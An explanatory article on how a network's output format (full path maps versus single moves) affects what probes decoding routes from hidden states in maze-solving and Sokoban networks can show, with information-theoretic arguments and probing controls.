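# How the output format affects what a decoded path shows in maze-solving networks

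## Maze-solving networks, their outputs and how hidden states are read

Maze-solving neural networks take a picture or grid of a maze and find a route through it. Researchers use them mainly as test beds, because a program can check any solution, generate harder mazes and compare the network with textbook search algorithms. Some, called path-output networks, return the whole route at once as a path map, a grid the size of the maze that marks every position as on or off the route. Others, called action-output agents, return only the next move, receive the changed board, and then return another move. Both kinds can carry a hidden state from one step of computation to the next. This is a set of internal numbers, usually one list (a vector) for each square of the maze, and much recent research is about what those numbers encode.

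Two studies found routes in networks' hidden states. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that receives a 30×30 maze and outputs the same grid with the path filled in. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read from HRM's hidden states whether a cell lies on the path and whether the path joins start and goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used the same method on an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban one move at a time. Their probes decoded, square by square, where the agent would later walk and push boxes, and the decoded directions mostly formed connected routes.

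These two similar findings support different conclusions. HRM outputs the whole route, and its last layers can draw that route only from the hidden state, so finding it there reveals little about how HRM solves mazes. The Sokoban agent has to output only one move, which doesn't require a route dozens of squares long in its hidden state. Planning is the obvious candidate explanation for that route.

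The output format is a confound, a second factor that would produce the same observation as the explanation being tested, which here is that the network plans. The observation alone therefore cannot separate the two. Alain and Bengio (2016) ran into a similar problem in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, the paper that introduced the linear probe. They found that an image classifier's classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers, and called this "purely an indirect consequence of enforcing this constraint on the last layer".

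HRM and the Sokoban agent also differ in ways other than output format. HRM learned from worked solutions and the agent from rewards, their architectures have little in common, and Sokoban is a harder puzzle than a maze. Comparing their results therefore raises the question of whether output format matters, but can't isolate its effect.

### The path-map task

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Maryland, introduced the path-map task in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021). They wanted to know whether a network that applies one block of layers many times can match a network with many different layers, and chose mazes because solving them takes several steps of reasoning. The input is a colour image with black walls, white corridors, and a red and a green square for the two ends. The target is a one-channel image of the same height and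 width, with a 1 at every pixel on the shortest path and a 0 everywhere else. They generated 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes (9×9, 11×11 and 13×13) and set aside 10,000 of each size for testing.

*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how the mazes are made. The program starts with a square grid of points and carves corridors by randomised depth-first search, which moves at random from point to point and backtracks at dead ends until it has reached every point. The corridors form a spanning tree, which connects all the points without loops, so exactly one path joins any two points. The program picks two points at random as the ends of the path and finds the path between them by breadth-first search. It then draws each cell as a 2×2 block of pixels and adds a border three pixels wide, so an n×n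 maze becomes an image 2n+6 pixels on a side. For a 9×9 maze, the image is 24×24 and the network has to label 576 pixels.

Because the solution is unique, scoring never penalizes a network for finding a different, equally good route. Swapping the start and the end doesn't change the label, so a path map shows which pixels are on the path but not the order of moves. A decoded path map therefore contains less information than a plan in the everyday sense, which would include what to do first.

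For each pixel the network outputs two numbers, called logits, one for "off the path" and one for "on the path", and the larger one decides the label. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained their networks on the average cross-entropy over all pixels. With N pixels, and with a for the logit of a pixel's correct label and b for the logit of its wrong one, the loss is

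$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b_i-a_i}}$$

Here q is the probability the network assigns to the correct label of pixel i. If a pixel has logits of 0 for "off" and 2 for "on", the network gives "on" a probability of about 0.88. The pixel then adds about 0.13 to the sum if it is on the path, and about 2.13 if it is not. Every pixel contributes, including those far from the start, so the network is trained directly to output the complete route.

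Scoring is stricter than the loss, since a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right. On mazes of 201×201 cells, this can hide how close a network came. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) reported that their network solved 74% of 100 such test mazes and got only one of 166,464 pixels wrong in another 20.

*DART* (2026), a paper on training recurrent networks to learn algorithms, still uses mazes from the same public package, with the same binary mask as the target.

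### DT-Net

The network that Bansal and colleagues trained on this task is the DT-Net, short for Deep Thinking network. It has three parts. An opening convolutional layer turns the maze image into a hidden state with 128 numbers per pixel. (A convolutional layer computes each position's new values from a small neighbourhood, here 3×3 pixels, using the same weights everywhere.) A block of four further convolutional layers then updates the hidden state, and the network applies this same block again and again. One application is an iteration. Finally an output head of three convolutional layers narrows the 128 numbers per pixel to 32, then 8, then the two logits. Written as a formula, with p for the opening layer, r for the block, h for the head and m for the number of iterations, the network computes

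$$f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$$

Because the block uses the same weights at every iteration, m can be larger in testing than in training. The earlier networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 iterations, solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five extra iterations raised that to over 70%. With many more iterations, however, their answers deteriorated, a failure that Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. DT-Net includes two changes to counter this.

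With recall, the network joins the original maze image to the hidden state at each iteration, and an additional convolutional layer merges the two before the block runs. Because the maze is always available, the network can repair damage to the hidden state. Bansal and colleagues replaced the hidden state with zeros after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze, and the network solved it again.

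The other remedy is the progressive loss, which scores the output after a random number of iterations. For each batch of mazes the training program draws a number n between 0 and m−1, and a number k between 1 and m−n. It runs the block n times and takes the resulting hidden state as a fixed starting point. It then runs the block k more times, applies the output head, and compares the path map with the full solution. With n = 7 and k = 5, for example, it scores the map after 12 iterations and adjusts the weights only for what the last five did with the state they received. The program also runs the network for all m iterations from the beginning and combines the two losses:

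$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$$

The progressive term is meant to stop the network from learning behaviour that depends on a particular iteration count, such as a trick that works only at step five. For mazes, the best results came with m = 30 and α = 0.01, which gives the term little weight. DT-Nets trained only on 9×9 mazes still solved an average of 97% of 59×59 mazes with the term, compared with 83% without it. No version without recall could solve mazes of that size.

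The progressive loss uses the complete route as its target whatever the iteration count. As a side effect, training favours hidden states from which the output head can decode as much of the route as possible, even early in the run.

HRM, built by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, follows the same general pattern but has two transformer modules, each with its own hidden state. The low-level state updates several times for each update of the high-level state, and the output head turns the high-level state into a label for each cell. The released model runs for up to 16 rounds and is trained on its intermediate outputs as well as its final one.

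### Agents that output moves

At each time step, an action-output agent receives an observation of the board and outputs a probability for every available move. It then makes one of those moves, which changes the board. The agent also carries its hidden state to the next time step, so earlier computation can influence later moves.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained such agents mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback is a numerical reward. Alongside the move probabilities their network outputs an estimate v of the total reward still to come. Suppose the agent made move a at time t and then collected a return g. Training shifts the weights in the direction

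$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

where π(a) is the probability the network gave to that move and θ stands for the weights. If the return was higher than the estimate, the move becomes more probable, and if it was lower, less probable. Guez and colleagues also trained the same networks by imitation, where the target is the move that an expert made. Neither method ever supplies a whole route as a target. Rewards do depend on moves far in the future, so training can favour foresight, but nothing in the output spells out what that foresight contains.

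Sokoban is the usual puzzle for this work. A player moves around a walled grid and must push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In the standard version, the playable area is 8×8 squares. The agent receives +10 for finishing the level, +1 for each box it pushes onto a target and −1 for each it pushes off again, and it loses 0.01 per step. An episode lasts at most about 120 steps. The public level set has 900,000 training levels, plus separate medium and hard sets that Guez and colleagues assembled from levels their own trained agents had failed to solve. Unlike the mazes, a Sokoban level usually has many solutions, so the correct route for a probe to predict is the one the agent goes on to take.

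Guez and colleagues designed an agent called the DRC, or Deep Repeating ConvLSTM. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory is arranged as a grid and updated by convolutions. The DRC stacks D of these layers and runs the stack N times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Most research uses DRC(3,3), which has three layers and three ticks. Each layer keeps the shape of the board, and in the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, its memory holds 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. After the last tick, the network flattens the whole grid into one long vector, and a few ordinary layers reduce that to a handful of move probabilities and the reward estimate. This output head discards the layout of the board, unlike DT-Net's, which keeps every pixel in its place. The DRC is small by current standards. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke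 and colleagues (2024) report 1.29 million parameters for theirs.

Guez and colleagues gave the DRC no search procedure and no model of the game's rules, yet it solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set after a billion steps of training. It also solved about 5% more of the medium levels when they made it wait a few steps before its first move. Extra time helps a system that searches, so this result gave researchers a reason to look for plans in the DRC.

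### Probes, baseline probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train after the network itself has finished training. It receives part of the hidden state and predicts some property that the researchers have chosen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method, which became popular in the study of language models, and its weaknesses. A linear probe uses only weighted sums. The smallest ones in Bush and colleagues' study take the 32 numbers at one square, g, and compute a score for each of five labels:

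$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The labels up, down, left and right give the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, and the label never means it won't push one off. The probe picks the label with the highest score. It has 32 weights for each of the five labels, or 160 parameters in total. The correct labels come from letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did. Running the probe on all 64 squares produces a board full of arrows, which is what a "decoded route" looks like.

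A probe with enough parameters and a view of the entire maze could learn to solve mazes itself, and its accuracy would then measure the probe's own ability to solve mazes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes this risk as a confounding factor separate from the output format. The usual check is to train the same probe in the same way on the raw input or on the hidden state of an untrained network, as a baseline. In the Sokoban study, the baseline probe received the seven numbers that encode what stands on a square, such as a wall, a box or a target. From those alone it can learn little more than that boxes are never pushed off a wall square. The gap in accuracy between the two probes is due to the network's own computation.

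The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy but be useless. Bush and colleagues therefore report the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels. This makes the rare directions count as much as "never".

Baseline probes do not control for the output format. In a network that outputs the path, a probe will decode the path much more accurately from the hidden state than from the raw maze image, because the network has computed the path and the image does not show it. This is true whether the network searched for the path, filled in dead ends or did something else.

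A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Taufeeque and colleagues insist on this point, as do Rodrigues and Kang. Researchers test for use with an intervention, changing the hidden state during a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues do this by adding a probe's own weights to the hidden state. For instance, to discourage the agent from taking a short corridor, they add the "never" weights at the squares along it and check whether the agent takes a longer route.

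For example, if the hidden state is (1, 0) and the probe's weights are (1, 2), the score is 1. Adding the weights to the state gives (2, 2) and raises the score to 6. Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose a target score and make the smallest change to the state that reaches it. For a target of 11, they would add the weights twice, giving (3, 4), and would not change a state that already scored higher. Rodrigues and Kang remove the probe's direction from the state, which makes the score zero.

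Interventions also need a control, since a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network. Bush and colleagues repeat their interventions with the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, and Rodrigues and Kang remove randomly chosen directions. An effect counts as evidence about the route only if it is clearly larger than the control's effect.

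## What a full-path output guarantees about the hidden state

The output head receives only the hidden state, so if a network draws the correct path map, its hidden state must contain the path. If this means only that the state has enough information to determine the path, the guarantee is easy to prove but almost trivial, because the maze itself also determines the path. A much stronger guarantee is that a simple decoder can extract the path from the state, and its strength depends on how simple the output head is.

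### Counting the bits

Call the maze X, its correct path Y, the hidden state after the last iteration Z, and the path map that the network draws Ŷ. The network computes Z from X, and then Ŷ from Z alone. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing can lose information about the path but never add any:

$$I(Y;Z) \ge I(Y;\hat{Y})$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. I(Y; Z) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the path before the hidden state Z is known, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If the network is always right, its output Ŷ equals the correct path Y, so the hidden state must carry all H(Y) bits of information about the path.

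In an example set of mazes, each maze has five two-way junctions. At every junction, one branch leads towards the goal and the other to a dead end, and all combinations are equally likely. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible routes, so H(Y) is 5 bits, and the final state of a network that solves all these mazes contains at least 5 bits of information about the route.

Real networks make mistakes, and Fano's inequality, another textbook result, covers them. With e for the fraction of mazes that the network gets wrong and M for the number of possible routes,

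$$H(Y|\hat{Y}) \le h(e) + e\log_2(M-1), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The term h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the drawn map is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about which of the remaining routes is correct when the map is wrong. At 90% exact accuracy, e is 0.1, and the two terms are 0.47 and 0.50 bits. The state must therefore carry at least 5 − 0.97, or about 4.0 bits. This minimum assumes the worst case, in which a wrong map gives no information about which remaining route is correct. If every wrong map were wrong at exactly one junction, only five routes would remain possible after an error, and the minimum would rise to 4.3 bits.

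Fano's inequality uses only the share of mazes that are entirely right. The test loss gives a finer bound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, analysed probes of language models and showed that any probe's cross-entropy puts a floor under the mutual information:

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy}$$

An output head is a decoder, like a probe, so the same bound should hold for it, with the network's test loss as the cross-entropy. This is an inference, since Pimentel and colleagues did not study output heads. Suppose a fifth of all pixels lie on the path. Without any other information, the uncertainty about a random pixel's label is 0.72 bits. If the test loss is 0.05 bits per pixel, the head's input for a pixel carries at least 0.67 bits of information about its label. Calculating this bound doesn't require training a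 probe.

### Why mutual information is too weak

All of this is correct, but it tells us very little. A maze with one solution determines its path, so the raw image of a five-junction maze already contains all 5 bits. So does any hidden state from which one could reconstruct the maze. In DT-Net, that almost certainly includes the state after the opening layer, before the first iteration, because 128 numbers per pixel are enough to distinguish different mazes. The state of an untrained network with random weights would pass the same test. Proving that the final state has at least 4.0 bits therefore doesn't show that solving added any information, since the state may have had all 5 bits beforehand.

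Pimentel and colleagues proved the equivalent result for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If different sentences always produce different vectors, one can in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study "ease of extraction" rather than the amount of information, but left open how to define it.

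They also argued that anyone estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. For mazes this advice is self-defeating, because the best probe would be a complete maze solver, which would do just as well on the raw image. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. Yet in their experiments, the probes extracted slightly less from BERT than from one such set of vectors in six of eleven languages, because a real probe learns from limited data and misses some of the information.

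Mutual information also can't distinguish the two kinds of network compared here. If a Sokoban agent always makes its most probable move, the starting board and the agent's weights determine everything it will do. A hidden state that only stores the board therefore carries full information about the agent's future route, whether or not the agent has planned anything.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the decoder's limits into account. One first chooses a set V of permitted decoders, for example all linear ones. The uncertainty about Y is then the average surprise of the best decoder in the set, and usable information is the amount by which access to Z lowers it:

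$$H_V(Y|Z) = \inf_{f\in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\right]$$

$$I_V(Z\to Y) = H_V(Y|\varnothing) - H_V(Y|Z)$$

Here f[Z](Y) is the probability that decoder f, given Z, assigns to the correct answer. The symbol ∅ stands for a decoder that receives no input, so it can learn only how common each answer is. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

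Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message determines the original text, so the two are equally informative given unlimited computing power. But a human reader, or a program that processes ordinary language, can get almost no information from the encrypted version. Decrypting it therefore raises the usable information from about zero to a large amount. Similarly, a maze image fully determines the path, but a simple decoder can't extract the path until a path-output network has done the equivalent of decryption.

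For example, a linear decoder might be given only the first pixel of one branch at one junction of the five-junction maze. In the raw image, this pixel is white whether or not the branch leads to the goal. The decoder's average surprise is therefore 1 bit, the same as without the image, and the usable information is zero. After the network has solved the maze, two weighted sums of the numbers at this pixel might give logits of 2 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. The decoder then assigns the correct label a probability of 0.88, its average surprise falls to 0.18 bits, and the usable information rises to 0.82 bits. The mutual information between the whole state and the route is 5 bits both before and after the network solves the maze.

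Xu and colleagues describe this growth as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets with the same measure, states more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality is a theorem about decoders without limits, and it still holds for them.

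In these terms, the difference in loss between a probe and a baseline probe on the raw maze estimates how much usable information the network's computation has added. This estimate depends on the chosen set of decoders, so a claim that a state "contains the path" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe. Xu and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate from a finite sample shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for more complex sets of decoders, so small sets also give more accurate estimates.

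### The output head as a decoder

Training a path-output network trains its output head to decode the path from the final hidden state. That state therefore has at least as much usable information about the path as the network's output demonstrates, for any set of decoders that includes the head. This follows from the architecture and doesn't require a probing experiment. The implications for a probe depend on the head.

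HRM has the simplest possible head. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* defines it as a single matrix θ that multiplies the high-level state at each cell, followed by a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. At an open cell the choice is in effect between the labels "path" and "free", and the network chooses "path" if

$$(\theta_{\text{path}}-\theta_{\text{free}})\cdot z > 0$$

where z is the list of 512 numbers at that cell. This is already a linear probe. A separately trained linear probe for path membership can therefore match HRM's own accuracy on these cells, and if it does worse, the fault lies in how the researchers trained it. A high score for such a probe is a property of the design.

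The guarantee covers only part of what Rodrigues and Kang decoded from HRM. The head never reads the low-level state directly. A decoder for that state exists because the state feeds into the last high-level update, but the decoder consists of a transformer module plus the head and is far from linear. The head is also linear and works cell by cell, so it does not compute properties of the whole grid, such as whether the path connects start and goal. Their probes for that property succeeded on both states, but the head does not guarantee this result.

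DT-Net's head gives a weaker guarantee. It has three convolutional layers, and the first two each end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If its filters are 3×3, the size Bansal and colleagues specify for the opening layer, each output pixel depends on a window of 7×7 pixels. A maze cell is two pixels wide, so this window spans three and a half cells. That is too small for solving a maze but large enough for local repairs, such as closing a one-pixel gap in the path or deleting a stray pixel. The output path may therefore be slightly better than any path that could be read from each pixel's numbers separately.

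A linear probe could even fail completely on a state that such a head reads perfectly. Suppose that two of a pixel's numbers, a and b, are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) off the path, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) on it. No weighted sum separates the two cases. A head with ReLUs can do it by computing

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b)+\text{ReLU}(b-a)$$

which is 0 off the path and 2 on it. If a linear probe fails on DT-Net, then, the path may still be there in a form that the head can read. If it succeeds, it shows that the path has a simpler form than the output strictly requires. That is a fact about how the network stores the path, and it has little bearing on how the network found it.

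The same reasoning applies to any earlier point in the run, with the rest of the network as the decoder. Each DT-Net iteration runs five convolutional layers, so for the state after iteration 10 of 30, the guaranteed decoder is the remaining 20 iterations and the head. Together these have 103 layers, which may well be enough to solve a small maze from scratch. For the state before the first iteration, the decoder is practically the whole network, and the guarantee means only that the network can solve mazes.

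### What the path map leaves out

A path map does not show the order or direction of the moves. A decoder could recover the order by starting at one end and following the path pixel by pixel, but it would then be computing the order rather than reading it from the hidden state. A probe that could read "this is the twelfth step" from a single pixel's hidden-state values would find information that the path map does not guarantee is there.

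A full-path output doesn't guarantee that the hidden state encodes distances either, because a maze can be solved without computing them. Breadth-first search spreads out from the start, records each square's distance from it, and traces the route back from the goal. Dead-end filling repeatedly deletes squares with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the route is left. In a maze without loops, both methods produce the same path map, but only breadth-first search computes distances. Finding the path in the final state is therefore equally consistent with both methods, while finding a reliable encoding of distance would favour breadth-first search.

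Rejected routes can disappear from the hidden state without affecting the output, because the target is 0 for a wall, for a corridor the network never explored, and for a dead end it explored and abandoned. A probe that could separate the last two cases would reveal something about the network's method.

Finally, a path can be readable without being in a form that the network's later computation can use. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, using the maze network that Bansal and colleagues released and 32 9×9 mazes that it solves. They froze each pixel's hidden vector at the iteration when its predicted label last changed, while the other pixels kept updating. The network then solved none of the mazes. It solved 28 when they froze each pixel two iterations after that change, and all 32 when they waited four. They also got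 32 correct solutions when they left the hidden state alone and stored each pixel's answer outside the network at the iteration of its last label change.

A pixel's label can be decoded a few iterations before its hidden vector can be frozen without harming the solution elsewhere in the maze. Zhou and colleagues do not know why. Other pixels may need the later updates to that vector, or its changes may also carry information about timing. They tested only one trained network on a small set of mazes, but a drop from 32 solved mazes to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

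### How scoring extends the guarantee in time

If the loss scores only the output after the last iteration, the head has to work only on the state after that iteration. The main experiments of Zhou and colleagues show what can happen to the earlier states. They trained looped transformers, which apply one transformer block repeatedly, to simulate Mealy machines. A Mealy machine reads a sequence of symbols and, after each one, updates its internal state and emits an output. The input had 32 symbols, and the network ran for 32 loops. At each position, the correct answer was the machine's state and output after the symbol at that position.

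Some networks were trained with a loss on only the last position. They got that position right in every test example at loop 32, but their accuracy fell to 22% by loop 64. They had also computed the earlier answers along the way, with position 5 correct at loop 5 and position 20 at loop 20. By loop 32 those answers had faded, and no example had all 32 positions readable at once. Other networks had the same architecture and training schedule, but their loss scored one randomly chosen position per example. In these networks, all 32 positions were readable in every example at loop 32 and in 96% of examples at loop 64.

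This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the output format. Both groups of networks computed the intermediate answers, but these stayed readable at the end only in the group whose loss covered them. The evidence comes from one artificial task with three networks per condition, not from mazes. Still, it suggests that the final state of a path-output network may contain a complete path because training scored it, and that an absent path would not prove that the network never computed one.

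Varying the number of loops also helps. When Zhou and colleagues scored only the last position, accuracy at loop 64 was 86% if they drew the number of loops at random from a range of nine values, and 30% if they fixed it at the same average.

DT-Net's progressive loss also varies the scored iteration, but it has little weight in training and does little for early iterations. With the 30-iteration maximum used for mazes, the random draws described by Bansal and colleagues select the first iteration in only one batch out of 900 and one of the first ten in about 7% of batches. The average selected iteration is about the 23rd. Five 3×3 layers can also carry information at most five pixels per iteration, so a signal needs about 80 iterations to cross the image of a 201×201-cell maze. Before then, no training method could make the route the head draws depend on the far side.

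In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the released network had the right answer to all 32 mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120. The output format does not guarantee this stability at late iterations. The network learned it, even though the loss never scored an iteration beyond the training maximum of 30.

HRM's loss covers the output after every round, so the linear guarantee applies after each round, but only as far as the output is correct at that point. Rodrigues and Kang found a valid path in 25% of HRM's outputs after the first round and in about 93% by the end.

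### Other ways to output a path

A network can also output the whole route as a list of moves. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, chose this format because they consider mazes easy for a network that can label every position of the image. Their Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) is a recurrent network in which every neuron processes its own recent history with its own weights. The output head reads the neurons' synchronisation rather than their current activity. The network computes synchronisation for pairs of neurons by multiplying their activities at each step and adding up the products, with less weight on older steps.

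*Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) adds a long-term memory to this design and compares the result, the Continuous Memory Machine (CMM), with the CTM and other networks on mazes of 39×39 squares. At each of 50 internal steps, the networks output 100 moves at once, each of which is up, down, left, right or wait. When a route is shorter than 100 moves, "wait" fills the remaining places.

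Both the CTM and the CMM have a linear head, so a linear probe on the synchronisation values can read every move that the output gets right. These moves give the route's order and direction, which a path map lacks. But to find out whether the route crosses a particular square, a decoder has to add up the moves from the start. The guarantee does not extend to a linear probe on the neurons' current activity, because synchronisation depends on products of activities over many steps.

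The loss covers only part of the full-path output. For each maze, it averages the error at two of the 50 steps, the one where the error is lowest and the one where the network is most certain. At those steps, it scores only the unbroken run of correct moves from the start of the route and the 25 moves after it. Training therefore extends the correct route outward from the start, and if a network stops improving early, the far end of its route is not guaranteed to be correct.

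Each score is an average over three training runs, and a maze counts as solved only if all 100 moves are right.

| Network | Correct moves | Solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| CMM | 96.3% | 61.6% |
| CTM | 88.8% | 37.4% |
| Differentiable Neural Computer, an older network with external memory | 82.7% | 13.8% |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 50.6% | 2.7% |
| Transformer | 41.4% | 0.7% |

The CMM's share of solved mazes had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across runs, and its best run reached 90.7%. If a network solved the five-junction mazes at the CMM's average rate, Fano's inequality would guarantee only 2.1 of the 5 bits, and only 0.9 bits at the CTM's rate. Regan and colleagues also report that the CMM's attention, which selects the parts of the image it reads, moves along the correct path while the network computes its answer. Producing the list of moves does not require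 attention to follow the path, so this movement is better evidence about the network's method than a decoded list would be.

Transformers often output a path one token at a time. Each token names the next cell, and the network receives its earlier tokens as input. Training scores the whole route, but the hidden state at each token only has to yield the next cell. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, nevertheless reconstructed the entire maze from the hidden state at a single token with a linear decoder. This shows that the network stores much more about the maze than the output requires, but not that it stores the solution.

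*Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) describes formats between these two. Its main method hides a random selection of the path's tokens and trains the network to predict all of them, which is meant to make it look further ahead than the next cell. In a variant, training hides everything after a random point, so the network has to predict the whole remaining route at once. On 10×10 mazes this variant got at most 73% of tokens and fewer than 4% of complete paths right, so requiring the full route as output guaranteed little.

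An agent that outputs single moves, such as the DRC, only has to make its next move readable. At a two-way junction, that move is 1 bit, and the output doesn't require any information about later junctions. The table compares the four formats for a network that always answers correctly. Its bit counts are for the route through the five-junction maze.

| Output format | Examples | What the head can read from the state | Guaranteed bits | What the output does not require |
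|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path map | DT-Net, HRM | Whether each position is on the route | 5 | Order, direction, distances, rejected routes |
| All moves at once | CTM, CMM | Every move, in order | 5 | A map of the squares on the route, rejected routes |
| Path token by token | Transformers of Ivanitskiy and colleagues | The next cell | At most 1 per token | The route beyond the next cell |
| Single move | DRC | The next move | At most 1 per move | All later moves |

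## What a single-move output leaves open

An agent that chooses one of four moves outputs at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits per time step, however long the route is. Writing down a 30-move route could take up to 60 bits, or somewhat fewer because walls rule out many moves. At any step the task requires at most 2 of those bits, and the agent can work out the rest later, when it sees the new board. The exact probabilities computed by the output head could carry more than 2 bits, but only the chosen move affects the game.

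The DRC's second output, its estimate of the reward still to come, requires a little more information than the choice of a move. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so an accurate estimate depends on roughly how many steps remain and on whether the agent will finish the level. The number of steps gives only the route's length, and very different routes can have the same length.

### Choosing the right move without a route

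The wavefront algorithm, a standard pathfinding method that *Benchmarking Highly Parallel Hardware for Spiking Neural Networks in Robotics* describes, gives every open square a number. The goal gets 0, and every other square gets one more than its lowest neighbour:

$$d(s) = 1 + \min_{s' \text{ next to } s} d(s')$$

If each square in the grid is numbered with its distance from the goal, an agent on a square numbered 12, with neighbours numbered 11 and 13, should move to the 11. No square is marked as part of a route.

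Suppose a signal spreads from the goal through the corridors, one square per iteration. To choose the correct move, the agent only has to detect which neighbouring square the signal arrives from first. No trace of the signal has to remain in the squares it has already crossed, so by the time the agent moves, its hidden state may contain the correct direction and nothing about the squares between the agent and the goal.

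Neuroscientists have proposed similar ways for animals to navigate without a list of future moves. In *Scale-Free Navigational Planning by Neuronal Traveling Waves* (Khajeh-Alijani, Urbanczik and Senn, 2015), waves of activity spread from the goal across a map of neurons, and the relative timing of neighbouring neurons gives the direction of the shortest path from every position. In *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity* (Ponulak and Hopfield, 2013), a wave changes the connections between neurons as it passes, and these changes form a field of directions that guides a simulated animal to its target.

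These methods are all searches, so an agent that outputs actions could still be searching even if we fail to decode a route from it. Other agents may choose their moves without searching, for example by following a wall or relying on habits that worked in training.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze solver of this kind, a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. The network receives an image of the maze and picks one of five actions (four moves and doing nothing), so its output carries at most 2.3 bits. In its training mazes, the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top-right 5×5 corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the corner anyway.

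Mini and colleagues looked for the location of the goal, not a route. They found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity tracks the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activity with activity from another maze and checked the most probable action at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value was often enough to send the network towards a new location. The network stores and uses a destination, but these experiments don't show how it gets from the destination to a move.

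### From a decoded route to a plan

Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. A decoded route is evidence only that the agent forms plans, and even that evidence could have other explanations. Researchers sometimes infer planning from decodability anyway. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), for instance, reports that a decoder predicted foraging agents' positions better than chance up to 50–100 time steps ahead, and treats this as support for a capacity to plan. But the position of an agent that patrols the same area out of habit would also be predictable.

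The table lists five rival explanations for a decoded route, with the controls that test them.

| Rival explanation | Controls |
|---|---|
| The probe solves the maze itself, using a copy of the input in the hidden state | The same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network; small probes; control tasks |
| The agent is deterministic, so its present state determines its future | Weak probes; comparisons between equally good routes |
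| The network computes a direction at every square, and the arrows join up | Squares off the route; moving the agent |
| An auxiliary training target asks for the future | Retraining without that target |
| The route is in the hidden state but has no effect on the moves | Interventions |

### A probe that solves the maze itself

The most general control for a probe's own abilities comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task. Each word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it wherever it occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels. A probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label, and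 its accuracy shows how much it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

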